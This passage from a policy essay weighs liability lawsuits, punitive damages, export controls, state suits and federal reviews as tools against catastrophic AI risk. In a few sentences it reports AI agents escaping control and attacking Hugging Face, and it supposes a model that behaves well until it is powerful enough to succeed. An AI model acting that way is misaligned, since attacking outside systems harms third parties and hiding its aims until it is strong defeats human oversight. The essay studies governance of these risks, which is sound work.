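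Weil doesn't expect courts to make the change alone. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he said a statute might resolve much of the concern about fair notice, because companies would know in advance what they could owe. A Nevada case gives this some support. According to the losing company's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), the state's supreme court upheld $160 million in punitive damages without applying the usual federal tests, because Nevada has a statute on the size of such awards. But notice alone might not remove the objection from the 2007 case.

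The best-developed plan for making lawsuits reach catastrophic risk therefore probably needs new legislation. Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, and courts can't require that on their own. Courts could apply strict liability without a statute by treating the training of unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. He thinks they should but probably won't, and strict liability would still leave the $5 billion gap.

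### Do small incidents come first?

Even with a statute, Weil's proposal depends on near misses happening before a catastrophe. If executives expect the first serious incident to be the catastrophe itself, the threat of punitive damages won't deter them. Weil accepts this, and says it isn't clear that any politically viable policy would do much about such risks.

The evidence from 2026 on AI agents is fairly favourable to him. The losses of control that OpenAI reported to California suggest that small failures are common, and someone could sue over the ones that hurt outsiders. Near misses may be much rarer with biological weapons, where a failed attempt might injure no one and leave no trace of the model's role. They would also be rare with a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to succeed.

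Near misses also have to be common enough for the company to afford the award. If the $500 billion company runs a 1 percent risk of a $16 trillion pandemic, the unpriced harm is 1 percent of $15.5 trillion, or $155 billion. If the near miss has less than a 31 percent chance of happening, the award exceeds the company's entire value, and the company again can't pay in full.

Jurors would also have to estimate the risk of something that never happened. In the first example, an expert who put the risk at 0.1 percent would support an award of $5 billion, while one who put it at 10 percent would support $500 billion, the company's entire value. Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because a company's decisions depend on the average amount it expects to pay. He adds that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and earlier, with less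 information. But a company can't pay more than it has, so very high estimates wouldn't fully offset very low ones.

Existing wrongful-death law would push the estimates down. In almost every state, a wrongful-death suit covers the survivors' losses but not the value of life to the person who died. Weil points out that, taken literally, this would make the damages for a quick and painless extinction zero. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would be an expected harm of $80 billion.

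### Which stage can each measure touch?

LawAI sorted existing federal powers by whether they could control AI hardware, the creation of models or their spread. Dividing development into more stages makes it easier to see where American developers face no binding safety condition.

| Stage | Non-legislative measures that could touch it | What binds American developers now |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | Export controls, cloud providers' terms, the Defense Production Act | No safety condition |
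| Training | Data protection and copyright law, the nonprofits' suit to block development | Limits on data, plus oversight by the nonprofit's safety committee at OpenAI |
| Internal use | The California and Iowa suits, the White House accord | Oversight by the same committee at OpenAI |
| Release | Federal reviews, export-control letters to single companies, European data protection orders | The committee's power to halt a release at OpenAI, plus any order to a particular company |
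| Aftermath | Damages, penalties, court orders | Liability for all of them, up to what they can pay |

None of the non-legislative measures at the first three stages requires American developers in general to show that a model is safe. Export controls restrict foreign customers, and limits on training data don't affect whether a model can design a pathogen.

The gap in coverage of internal use is probably the most serious, since OpenAI hadn't released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One statute, California's SB 53, does require large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law doesn't let the state stop that use, but no non-legislative measure requires even the summary from every large developer.

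### Evidence that some measures reach further

The federal reviews under Executive Order 14409 are a partial exception to the sceptics' charge, because they test for a dangerous capability before release rather than after someone is harmed. But developers can decline the reviews, which cover only hacking. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the government has no explicit public criteria for the "trusted partners" who get a model early. Without such criteria, outsiders can't judge whether those partners can handle the model safely.

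OpenAI's agreement with California is a stronger exception, because the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release over a risk that has never hurt anyone. But the committee isn't publicly known to have used this power, and the agreement covers only OpenAI.

The states' claims over rogue agents fit the criticism better than they first appear to. They followed an attack with a known victim, and Bernard and Hendrix found that the October complaints mostly concerned harms such as suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and even poor tax advice. But if a judge grants the testing order California wants, a suit over one attack will have led to a control on internal use that applies before harm occurs.

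### Can these tools be extended, or do they divert effort?

Supporters of building on existing tools can point to powers that officials have barely tried. The National Security Agency's tests could cover biology as well as hacking if the president amended his order. LawAI explains that, under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. BIS could therefore try to require a licence before a developer's foreign employees worked on an unreleased model. This would be a crude way to get a safety test, and it would disrupt most frontier developers because they employ many foreign researchers.

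Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan both think courts can extend injury law to frontier AI, but they disagree about how much to rely on it. Weil would make liability the centre of AI governance and add rules where it fails. He worries that regulation might displace lawsuits, and wants any new statute to expressly preserve them. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because it takes more account of AI's benefits to people who don't pay for them. He also thinks no change to the liability rules can fully stop lawsuits from discouraging research into new risks, so the government, or neutral experts with real authority, must check that developers do that research properly.

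Their disagreement depends largely on what developers don't yet know. Weil argues that a regulator can require established precautions but not ones that nobody has invented, whereas a company that has to pay for its risks will look for new ones. But punitive damages could also give that company more reason not to learn how dangerous its model is, because an internal memo estimating a 1 percent chance of catastrophe could become the basis for a $50 billion award. A rule requiring developers to investigate their models' risks would address this problem more directly than a larger penalty.

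Ramakrishnan's argument also resembles the complaint that measures against present harms divert effort from preventing catastrophic ones. A developer facing dozens of lawsuits over harm to teenagers may move engineers from containing agents to checking users' ages. Weil warns that, under his own plan, companies might similarly work hard to eliminate the small incidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large risk behind them. Eliminating those incidents would also remove the warnings that everyone else relies on.

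These measures could plausibly divert developers' safety staff from catastrophic risk, but the effect is hard to measure because developers don't publish how they divide that staff. The measures are less likely to divert the attorneys general and injury lawyers who bring the cases, most of whom wouldn't otherwise be working on catastrophic risk. Consumer-protection suits are also how the issue of rogue agents came before state judges.

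A settlement could also reduce the pressure for a law. The states' tobacco settlement may have made the problem seem less urgent to Congress, which took another 11 years to act. But Congress had been slow before the settlement too, so it might have delayed anyway.
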